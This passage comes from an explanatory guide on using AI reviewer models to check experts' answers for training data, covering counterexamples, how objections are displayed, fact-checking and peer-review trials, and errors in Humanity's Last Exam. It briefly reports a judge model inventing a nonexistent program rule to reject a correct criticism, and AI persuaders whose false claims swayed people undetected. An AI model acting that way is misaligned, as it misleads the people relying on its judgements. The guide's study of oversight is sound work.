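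In the coin example, arithmetic proved the program's answer wrong. Here the only evidence against the rule is the physician's reaction to the case. That reaction may be less reliable than the rule, because the rule may reflect years of practice and the reaction may depend on how vividly the model described the patient. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the result of revising general principles, judgements about cases, or both until they fit together.

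The expert may also agree that the case is a real exception but leave the rule unchanged because the case is very rare. A rubric with forty exceptions is harder to apply, and graders may make more mistakes with it than they would if it left out the rare ones.

### Cases outside the claim's conditions

A reviewer model may propose a case that the claim doesn't cover. For example, it may propose a case with only coins of 3 and 4, even though the user's request guaranteed a coin worth 1. The change-making program can't pay 6 with these coins, because it takes a 4 and then has no coin for the remaining 2, but this doesn't disprove the claim. Software can reject such cases automatically when the claim's conditions are precise. For a claim in ordinary language, the developer can have the reviewer model list each condition and explain how the case meets it, so that the expert can see where the argument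 fails.

Conditions that the expert left unstated are harder to handle. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected were extremely simple objects, such as a graph with a single point or the trivial group, an algebraic structure with one element. One response used the phrase "literal counterexample" for its example. Several included an explanation that they refuted the conjecture exactly as written, followed by suggested changes that would save it. The researchers suspect that, in at least some cases, the authors had meant the amended version.

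Counterexamples that rely on a missing condition are nitpicks if the only readers are specialists who will fill it in. They are more useful for a rubric, because the grading model may apply it literally. The reviewer model can irritate the expert less by proposing the missing condition ("Did you mean groups with more than one element?") instead of saying the claim is false.

### Invented facts

Some counterexamples have to be real, while others can be imaginary. To refute the claim that no court has ever enforced a certain type of contract, a reviewer model needs an actual decision. To show that a rubric is too lenient, it can make up an answer, because the rubric has to handle any answer the trained model might write. A legal hypothetical can have invented facts, such as a buyer who built a house on the land, but the law applied to them has to be real. Requiring sources only for the parts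 that must be real would save the expert time.

The model that checks a counterexample can also make things up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a case in which one model defended a program, another criticised it, and a third judged the dispute. The critic correctly pointed out that the program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The judge wrote that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but no such rule existed. The judge rejected the criticism with a stated confidence of 0.99.

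The critic was also mistaken, because it said the program printed 0 when it actually printed 4. Its counterexample was still right, since both numbers are wrong answers. Running the program once would have corrected both models. When no program can do the check, an expert who finds an error in the reviewer model's account should still ask whether the case itself refutes her claim.

### When the search finds nothing

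A failed search for counterexamples doesn't prove that a claim is true. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A language model can do better than random testing if it picks the kinds of input that cause failures, or worse if it keeps trying variations on the same idea.

A failed search for a counterexample can count as evidence for a claim if the developer knows how often the reviewer model finds counterexamples to false claims. Suppose 5% of an expert's claims are false and the model finds counterexamples to 58% of the false ones, the top first-try score on SymCE. If it never gives an invalid counterexample, about 2% of the claims left are still false. Reporting all the remaining claims as "verified" would overstate this result, and the success rate may be much lower on an expert's claims than on university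 algebra.

A search that finds no counterexample proves a claim only if it covered every case that could matter. This is possible for the claim that always taking the largest coin that fits makes change with the fewest coins. Dexter Kozen and Shmuel Zaks proved in 1994 that if this method fails for a given set of coins, it fails for some amount smaller than the sum of the two largest coins. For American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, a program therefore has to check only amounts below 35 cents. It finds no failure, so the method works for those coins at every amount. Claims about patients, contracts or good writing have no such limit on the cases to check.

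## Showing objections to the expert

An expert may ignore a correct objection or accept a wrong one. How often she does either depends partly on how the developer presents the objections: when she sees them, how many there are, how much of the reviewer model's reasoning she sees, and whether a second model provides counterarguments.

Suppose a tax adviser writes in a model answer that US gift tax never applies to gifts between spouses. The reviewer model has found that the unlimited exemption for spouses doesn't cover gifts to a husband or wife who is not a US citizen.

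### Before, during or after the expert's own judgement

If the reviewer model comments before the adviser has formed a view, she can use its comments from the start and avoid writing a draft she will have to change. But she may look only where the comments point, and the developer can't tell what she would have thought without them. The people who worked with CriticGPT began with a form that already contained its critique. Contractors at Meta copied invented details from a model's drafts into their own answers.

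Comments that arrive while she is writing can stop her from building three more paragraphs on a mistake. They also interrupt her, and some will be premature. For example, she may have been about to mention non-citizens.

The third option is to show the objections only after the expert has committed to an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites experiments in which asking people for an initial decision before showing them an AI system's advice reduced over-reliance. Accepting advice takes almost no effort compared with checking it, so people who haven't yet thought about a case have a reason to accept it. The disadvantage is that an expert who has finished a piece of work may not want to reopen it.

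A recorded first judgement also lets the developer measure reliance directly:

over-reliance = right first judgements that became wrong after a wrong flag ÷ all right first judgements that received a wrong flag

under-reliance = wrong first judgements that stayed wrong after a right flag ÷ all wrong first judgements that received a right flag

If the AI wrongly flags 20 of the adviser's correct statements and she responds by changing 5 of them to incorrect ones, her over-reliance is 25%. Without a record of her judgement before she saw each flag, the developer can't tell whether the flag changed her answer.

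### A verdict, reasons or only evidence

The reviewer model could give the adviser a bare verdict that her statement is wrong. It could add its reasoning about citizenship. Or it could show her a passage on non-citizen spouses from the tax authority's guidance and let her draw the conclusion. She could guess from being shown the passage that there is a problem, but she would have to read it to find out what the problem is.

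Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared displays like these in a study of fact-checking. The task was to decide whether single sentences were accurate. All 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers give an invented example about phosphorus and nitrogen, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

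The people in the experiments were not experts. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on demonstrations by skilled human raters. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Because its output always had these parts, the researchers could show people some parts and hide the rest.

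### Routing by the AI's confidence

The researchers first measured how accurate the AI and the raters were separately. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. Taking the majority vote of several raters for each sentence raised the raters' accuracy to 80.6%.

They then used the AI's verdict for sentences where its confidence was above 62% and the raters' vote for the rest. To measure confidence, they ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and calculated the share of the remaining verdicts that agreed with the majority. If 33 outputs were usable and 20 of them called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of about 61%, so the raters' vote decided.

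This rule sent 280 sentences to the raters. On these the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human vote was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638 the AI was right about 92% of the time. The overall accuracy was therefore

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 = 89.3%

Routing beat the AI alone, even though the raters were worse than the AI overall. It worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well and the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

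A developer could use the same method to save experts' time by asking them only about cases where an AI grader is unsure. But if the grader were confident and wrong about a whole topic, experts would never see that topic, so the developer would also need to send them a random sample of the cases where the grader is confident.

### How each display affected accuracy

For the next round, Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different display. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure. These sentences were a hard test for any kind of assistance, because the AI was worse at them than the people it was helping.

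The AI's material appeared above the sentence, so raters saw it before they had committed to an answer. A warning told them that it could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters were right under five of the ten conditions:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
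| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Only the display with search results and quotations, which the researchers call evidence, significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no significant harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts made raters even more accurate when the AI was right but far less accurate than people without help when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

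Showing the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem. Raters who saw a verdict with a label such as "low (65%)" also did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only a verdict did worse by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

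Quotations may have helped because a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence. For example, the AI might find the right web page but misread it, and a rater who sees only the page can read it correctly. Software had also checked that each quotation came from the search results, so the raters didn't have to worry about invented ones. But they spent longer on each sentence than people without help, as did raters with every other display.

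Whether to show verdicts depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is p, reasoning and verdicts give better results than evidence alone when

86p + 45(1 − p) > 79.3p + 64(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 74%. This assumes that each display would have the same effects on easier sentences. Jain and colleagues did find that some of the fuller displays beat evidence alone where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI did better by itself than people with any kind of help.

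Flags on an expert's work may be correct much less than 74% of the time. In the earlier example of an expert who is wrong about 5% of the time, only about a fifth of the reviewer model's objections would be correct, so it would be risky to show her confident verdicts. A developer could instead show her the two passages that conflict, or the case that might refute her claim, and leave out the model's conclusion. For objections without such evidence, such as that an explanation is badly organised, the developer would have to show the model's reasons.

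### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues then combined routing with the evidence display. They needed more ratings per sentence to take a majority vote, so they opened the task to everyone in the pool, including people who had taken part before. On the 280 hard sentences, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was 84.5% accurate. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% when routing to raters without help.

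But the 89.3% came from the first round, when the raters were new to the task. Many had practised by the later run, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the gain.

A third round supports that explanation. Working without help, individual raters now got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. The researchers ran four conditions at the same time and combined each with routing:

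| What raters saw in the third round | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Evidence only | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, because practised raters were still better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

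This result may matter more for experts than the 91.3% does, because an expert is skilled from the start and so may resemble a practised rater more than a new one. But practice at checking facts is different from knowledge of a field, and a model could still help the tax adviser by finding a rule she had never needed. The AI in this study was also built on a 2024 model, and newer models might find better evidence.

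A display that worked in a pilot may stop working later. To check, developers could withhold the reviewer model's comments on a random sample of tasks with known answers and compare the experts' accuracy with and without them. If the comments stopped helping, the difference would shrink.

### What other experiments on human-AI teams found

The DeepMind results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was g = −0.23, where g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples. Teams gained when people were better than the AI at the task, and lost when the AI was better.

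Routing uses this pattern. The DeepMind raters did worse than the AI on the full set of sentences, even with help. On the 280 sentences, they did better than the AI, and a suitable display could improve their ratings further.

A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from a much smaller set of results, since few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage and call for larger independent checks.

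They also found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself and that crowd workers gained less than other participants. Both findings seem to conflict with the DeepMind study. The first conflicts less than it seems to, because explanations can raise average performance if the AI is usually right and still mislead people when it is wrong. The second suggests that experiments with crowd workers could understate how much experts would gain. Both findings come from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so neither shows that explanations or expertise caused the difference.

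### Two reviewer models on opposite sides

A developer could also use a small version of debate, the method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One model would argue against the adviser's statement and another would argue for it, so that she hears both sides.

Raters in the DeepMind study who saw two opposing cases didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either. They scored 64.9%, clearly below the 73.3% scored with evidence alone. This was also slightly below the score without help, though that difference could be chance. The raters may have ignored the arguments. The two cases together were twice as long as any other display, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Neither case replied to the other, so this setup didn't test a full debate with rebuttals.

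Earlier experiments with human judges gave mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did help. Jain and colleagues' explanation is that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read, and did little when the judge had the same information.

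An expert often knows more about her field than either model, so debate may add little to her judgement of ordinary cases. It helps more when the models have read something she hasn't, such as a 300-page set of regulations. Each model can then quote the passages that support its side, and she can compare them.

The format has a drawback even when it works as intended. Jain and colleagues cite work showing that explanations for both sides reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Giving a strong objection and a weak defence equal space can make a clear mistake look like an open question.

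### Feedback to experts at ICLR

The DeepMind raters were judging a chatbot's sentences, but in the 2025 trial at ICLR, an AI system commented on experts' own writing. The experts were the conference's paper reviewers, called "referees" here to avoid confusion with the reviewer model. They were writing expert judgements to a deadline, though not as training data.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe the system. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers instructed it not to add new criticisms of the paper. It used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with different instructions:

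1. Two models separately read the paper and the referee's report, and each drafted comments on the report.
2. A third model merged the two lists.
3. A fourth checked that the comments were accurate and clear, and removed trivial ones. Its instructions included examples of nitpicks.
4. A fifth put each comment next to the passage it was about.

The result then had to pass four automatic tests, which checked, for example, that each comment was constructive and did more than repeat the referee's words. If it failed, the whole process ran once more, and if it failed again, the referee received nothing. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per report.

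The system waited an hour after a referee submitted a report, so that the referee could first fix typos and make other small changes. Only the referee and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments. The referee could ignore them, and the system never edited a report.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reports to go through the system. It sent comments on 18,946 of them. Another 2,692 needed none, and 829 sets of comments failed the tests. Not counting edits of just a few characters, referees later revised 26.6% of the reports that had received comments, compared with 9.4% of reports in the control group.

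The two rates cover slightly different kinds of report, because the system sent no comments on reports that were already well written, while the control group included such reports. Even if we count every report chosen for the system and assume that referees revised none of those that got no comments, the rate is 22.4% (5,031 out of 22,467). That is still more than twice the control group's rate, so the comments clearly caused many referees to revise.

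Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reports with their earlier versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reports from those whose referees had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the 89% doesn't describe revised reports in general. Length may also have influenced the preferences, since revised reports grew by an average of 80 words, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to rate longer reports more highly.

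When the system was assigned to a referee's report, authors' replies in the later discussion were about 6% longer and the referees' answers were 5.5% longer. The proportion of papers accepted did not change significantly.

### Why accepting a comment doesn't make it correct

Most of the comments asked for more detail, and a referee can add detail to a mistaken criticism. For example, a referee who wrongly believes a paper lacks a comparison with an older method might respond by naming the method and explaining at length why the comparison matters. The report would become clearer and longer, but the criticism would still be wrong.

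The trial offers little evidence about factual errors. The system had to be certain that a referee had made a mistake and quote the part of the paper that showed it, so it rarely commented on misunderstandings. In one exception, a referee asked about results for Llama, Meta's language model, and the system replied that a table in the paper already seemed to contain some for Llama 2. The referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. A reader can check this kind of correction against the paper, unlike a comment such as "Be more specific", which has no right answer.

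In another case, a referee wrote that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the referee copied both into the report word for word. This counted as a successful comment in the trial. If an expert did the same when writing training data, a model would learn from an AI system's sentences under the expert's name, which the bans on contractors' use of AI are supposed to prevent.

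Thakkar and colleagues counted 12,222 comments that referees had adopted, fewer than one in five of those sent. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same model that had written the comments, to decide whether a referee had adopted each one. Having specialists judge each comment against the paper, as the scientists did in the study of *Nature* papers, would have tested correctness more directly.

Rejection is no better as a measure. Referees who submitted early revised more often than those who submitted near the deadline, so some referees probably rejected comments only because they had run out of time. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the referees about the system. 78.4% had intended to revise, but only 56.9% did. Both figures are probably too high for referees in general, because the respondents were volunteers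 recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers, and they revised about twice as often as the referees in the trial.

Some who hadn't revised thought the comments were redundant or only about wording. One said the system had misread the action the report already recommended. Another blamed laziness.

The more experienced referees in the survey were less likely to revise, though the correlation was weak (−0.30). One possible explanation is that they wrote better reports with less to fix. Another is that they were more reluctant to accept correction, which would be under-reliance. The survey can't distinguish between the two. Similarly, a developer who saw that senior experts rejected more flags wouldn't know why until someone checked the flags.

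AI feedback may also change how experts work afterwards. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment covering over 31,000 preprints (papers posted before formal review). Authors who received AI comments used language models more in their later papers. Experts who train models might pick up the same habit, even on projects that forbid it.

### How many objections to show

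At ICLR, a report that received comments usually got three or four, but one got seventeen. Among referees who revised, those with fewer comments adopted a larger share of them. Fatigue could explain this, since a person who has just dealt with ten comments may skim the eleventh. But the researchers didn't assign the number of comments at random, so the longer lists may have gone to more careless referees or contained weaker comments. To isolate fatigue, a developer would have to show some experts three objections to a piece of work, show others the same three plus seven more, and compare how the two groups handled the shared three.

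Even if experts never tire, a short list can be better because unlikely objections take more time to check per error found. Suppose a reviewer model has four objections to a piece of work, with chances of 80%, 60%, 20% and 10% of being right, and the expert needs three minutes to check each one. Checking the first two takes six minutes and finds 1.4 real errors on average, or about four minutes per error. Checking the other two also takes six minutes but finds only 0.3 errors on average, or twenty minutes per error. The developer might show only the first two for a routine travel question, but for a drug dose, finding an error may be worth twenty minutes.

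Short lists can leave out important objections. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 fifteen criticisms of a paper instead of five, it found many more of the important faults, and its precision hardly changed. Instead of fixing the limit, the developer could base it on the expected downside of showing each objection. The number shown would then vary with the quality of the work and could be zero. The developer could also put doubtful objections behind a button, so that an expert with time to spare can ask for them.

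Several objections may also have a single cause. If the tax adviser has forgotten about non-citizen spouses, the reviewer model may object to four sentences that depend on the same mistake. Merging these objections into one, as the third model in the ICLR system did with duplicate comments, gives her one decision instead of four.

### When an objection persuades too well

The number of claims in an objection also affects how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In its first experiment, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved participants'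 ratings by 8.3 points more, and AI systems by about 13 points more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, an average of 294 words per message compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it for about eight hours. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed people's minds more.

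Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied.

In these experiments, the experts were the persuaders, and their audience was ordinary survey participants. The topics were political questions without a single right answer. An expert would recognise more false claims in her own field. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), but knowing a good deal about a policy doesn't make someone a specialist. The AI was also told to persuade, whereas a reviewer model's task is to find errors.

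Still, an expert is in a similar position to those participants if a flag contains twelve claims and she has time to check two. She may concede because the case looks strong as a whole. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting each flag to the claims the objection needs and requiring a source for each factual claim. For the tax adviser, a single passage on non-citizen spouses would be enough. A limit would also make correct flags less persuasive, but that should matter little if the expert can check them.

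When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for training data than for politics, because an expert may change a correct answer and return to her original view a month later, after the developer has already trained a model on the changed version. The developer could find some of these cases by asking her to judge a sample of the changed answers again after a few weeks, without showing her the flags.

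## Deciding who is right when reviewer and expert disagree

An expert who reads a flag and still rejects it leaves the developer with two conflicting judgements. Suppose a pharmacist writes a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult and gives the answer as 4 grams. The reviewer model's answer is 3 grams. There are three possible explanations:

- The expert is wrong.
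- The reviewer model is wrong.
- The question is ambiguous, and both answers are defensible.

In this case the question is ambiguous. The usual limit is 4 grams, but some American labels set it at 3 grams for people taking the drug without a doctor's supervision. A developer who sees only the two numbers can't know this. Until someone investigates, the developer has to go by how often experts and the model make mistakes.

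### How the model's accuracy changes the odds

Some projects want questions that current models find hard, so they keep only those on which a model's answer differs from the expert's. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and assume that:

- 5% of the experts' answers are wrong.
- The model is right on 80% of questions, whether or not the expert is right.
- The model never repeats an expert's wrong answer.

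All 50 questions with wrong answers pass the filter, because the model never agrees with them. Of the 950 questions with right answers, the model gets 190 wrong, and these pass too. The share of kept questions with a wrong answer key (the answer that the project counts as correct) is therefore

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 50 ÷ 240 ≈ 21%

A better model makes this share larger, because it removes more of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones:

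| Model's accuracy | Questions kept, out of 1,000 | Kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 905 | 6% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

The same figures apply when a developer has to settle a dispute. If the model is right 80% of the time, the expert is probably right when they disagree, but if the model is right 95% of the time, the odds are about even.

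When the expert is wrong, the model can be wrong too. With 80% accuracy, the model correctly answers 40 of the 50 questions that the expert got wrong and gives a different wrong answer to the other 10. Whoever settles the dispute therefore needs to be able to choose "neither".

Ambiguous questions are also overrepresented among the disagreements. Suppose another 4% of the questions have two defensible answers and the model picks the expert's answer half the time. These questions would make up 8% of the disagreements with the 80% model and 17% with the 95% model.

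The accuracy in the formula must be the model's accuracy on this kind of question. A model that gets 95% on a standard medical exam might get 50% on a specialist's hardest cases, in which case only about one disagreement in ten would come from a wrong key. The third assumption can also fail. If the model repeats half of the expert's wrong answers, the share of wrong keys among the disagreements falls from 21% to 12%, but the 25 wrong answers it repeats look confirmed. A project that uses the model to check training data would accept them, though one that keeps only hard questions would throw them away.

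A second model can help show who is right when the reviewer and the expert disagree. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and each model is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the models' mistakes are unrelated, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. When both models give the same answer and the expert gives a different one, the expert is wrong about 89% of the time. That figure would be much lower if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

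### What happened with Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of expert knowledge that used this kind of filter. The test is meant to measure models rather than train them, but its contributors did similar work to experts who write training questions. Each supplied a question, an answer and an explanation. One sample question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

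The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tried each question on up to six models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions the models couldn't answer correctly. People with graduate degrees then reviewed these questions, and the organisers chose 2,500 for the public test, but they didn't expect the reviewers to verify every solution in full. The models' disagreement with an expert's answer was taken as a sign that the question was hard,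 though it could also mean that the answer was wrong.

If every attempt was a separate question, about 19% of questions passed the filter. If 5% of the submitted answers were wrong and all the questions with wrong answers passed, those questions would have made up about 27% of what the reviewers received. This estimate is rough because the 5% is an assumption and some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

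In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used outside experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

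The organisers ran their own audits, recruiting students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public test. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%.

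The gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes partly from how each side counted. The organisers calculated that their figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed. So more than a quarter of the questions that at least one expert disputed held up after further discussion. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the official answer that the others had missed, such as a paper from decades earlier.

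In their defence, the organisers also said that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, whereas outside reviewers had looked for an answer that was correct regardless of the options. This is a fair objection, although a clearly worded question would have prevented the mistake. The organisers added that other questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may not be able to check in published papers. But a developer has little reason to trust an answer that nobody else can check, and a model trained on it would learn any mistake the contributor made.

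The organisers and authors also helped judge their own questions, which may have lowered the 18% figure. Even so, 18% is high for a test of expert knowledge. If all the disputed answers in the public test are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

The organisers then offered rewards to people who reported errors, and checked each report themselves, with the author's help where appropriate. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search. They plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

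The filter could also have been more useful. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a second expert should review the question before the project accepts it. Questions on which the models all give different answers are more likely to be hard.

### Ways to settle a dispute

If a program or a proof checker can settle the disagreement, the developer should use it first. Running the change-making program on coins of 1, 3 and 4 takes less than a second, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Most of the work is in writing the check, and an hour spent on that is easier to justify for a thousand claims of the same kind than for one. As in the search for counterexamples, the main weaknesses are that tests can miss a failing input and that a formal version of a claim can differ from what the expert meant.

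Looking up a source usually takes minutes. For the paracetamol question, it would turn up both the 4-gram and the 3-gram limit, revealing the ambiguity. But a source may be outdated, and sources may conflict. Someone who stops at the first paper that contradicts the expert may miss a later one that supports her. Sources also can't settle many questions, such as whether an explanation suits a frightened patient.

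A second expert can judge a question that no source covers. She should answer it herself before she sees the first expert's answer or the AI reviewer's. The developer can then show her both answers in random order, without revealing which came from a person, because she might otherwise defer to her colleague or distrust the AI. AI-written text often has a recognisable style, so it helps to rewrite both answers in the same short format.

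A second expert's opinion costs at least as much as the first and may not be enough to settle who is right. In the 240 disagreements with the 80% model, 50 of the expert's answers are wrong. If the second expert judges 90% of the answers correctly, she rejects 45 of the 50 wrong ones, but also 19 of the 190 right ones. Only 70% of her rejections are correct, and a developer who replaced every answer she rejected would discard 19 right ones.

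A panel of three experts who vote separately would do better than one expert. If each member is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time, and about 90% of its rejections are correct. At half an hour per dispute, one expert needs 120 hours for the 240 disagreements and the panel needs 360. The developer could save much of this time by consulting the other two members only when the first rejects the original answer. But specialists who learned from the same textbook may share a mistake. The most senior member may also sway the others in a discussion, so members should record their votes before they talk.

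If the question is ambiguous, it is often better to rewrite it. The pharmacist could ask for the limit "under medical supervision", and 4 grams would be the only right answer. If no rewording removes the disagreement, the developer can keep both answers with the reasons for each. A vote is the wrong method in either case, because both answers are defensible. Keeping both takes little of the experts' time, but it makes automatic grading harder because the grader has to accept either answer. It can also become an excuse for leaving a mistake in the data when nobody wants to tell a colleague that she is wrong.

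### Sending the most suspicious items to people

Few projects can afford a second expert for every item, so developers have to choose which ones to check. In its fact-checking study, DeepMind chose items by the AI's confidence in its own verdict. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels all the data, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Developers could use the same method to choose which of an expert's answers a colleague should recheck.

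Let p be the estimated probability that a label is wrong, and let B be the number of labels that people have time to review. Lin and colleagues compare three rules for setting each label's chance of review:

- Normalisation: B × p ÷ (the sum of p over all labels)
- Exponential weighting: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s(p − c))), where c sets the point at which the chance is one half and s sets how sharply it rises
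- Thresholding: 1 if p is at or above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise

Suppose five labels have estimated error probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a person has time to review only one. Normalisation gives the most suspicious label a 45% chance of review and each of the two least suspicious a 5% chance. Thresholding with a cutoff of 0.7 always picks the most suspicious label. Exponential weighting gives nearly the same result as thresholding when s is large.

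The resulting data mixes labels that people have checked with labels that they haven't. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels. Lin and colleagues adjust it as follows:

loss = average of [machine loss + (human loss − machine loss) × r ÷ π]

The machine loss uses the machine's label and the human loss uses the human's. The value of r is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 if not, and π is the item's chance of review. If π is 0.25, a correction counts four times, because it also represents similar items that nobody reviewed. On average, the result equals the loss from having people label everything.

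This works only if every item that might be wrong has some chance of review. Thresholding gives items below the cutoff no chance, so no correction accounts for their errors. A very small chance of review, π, also makes training unstable, because a single correction counts a hundred times when π is 0.01. On a set of car photographs, normalisation produced a model that was right 11.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for either of the other rules.

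The table shows how often the final models were right when Lin and colleagues used exponential weighting. GPT-4o was both the labeller and the critic.

| Task | Share of labels for human review | GPT-4o's labels only | With human corrections | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR10) | 11.5% | 81.6% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 21.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
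| Car models | 9.6% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| Emotion in text | 18.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Irony in text | 33.8% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 61.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

People reviewed between a tenth and a third of the labels, and the final models came within two percentage points of full human labelling on five of the six tasks. The researchers set the amount of review to match GPT-4o's error rate, which they knew because the data already had human labels. A developer with new data would first have to estimate that rate from a sample.

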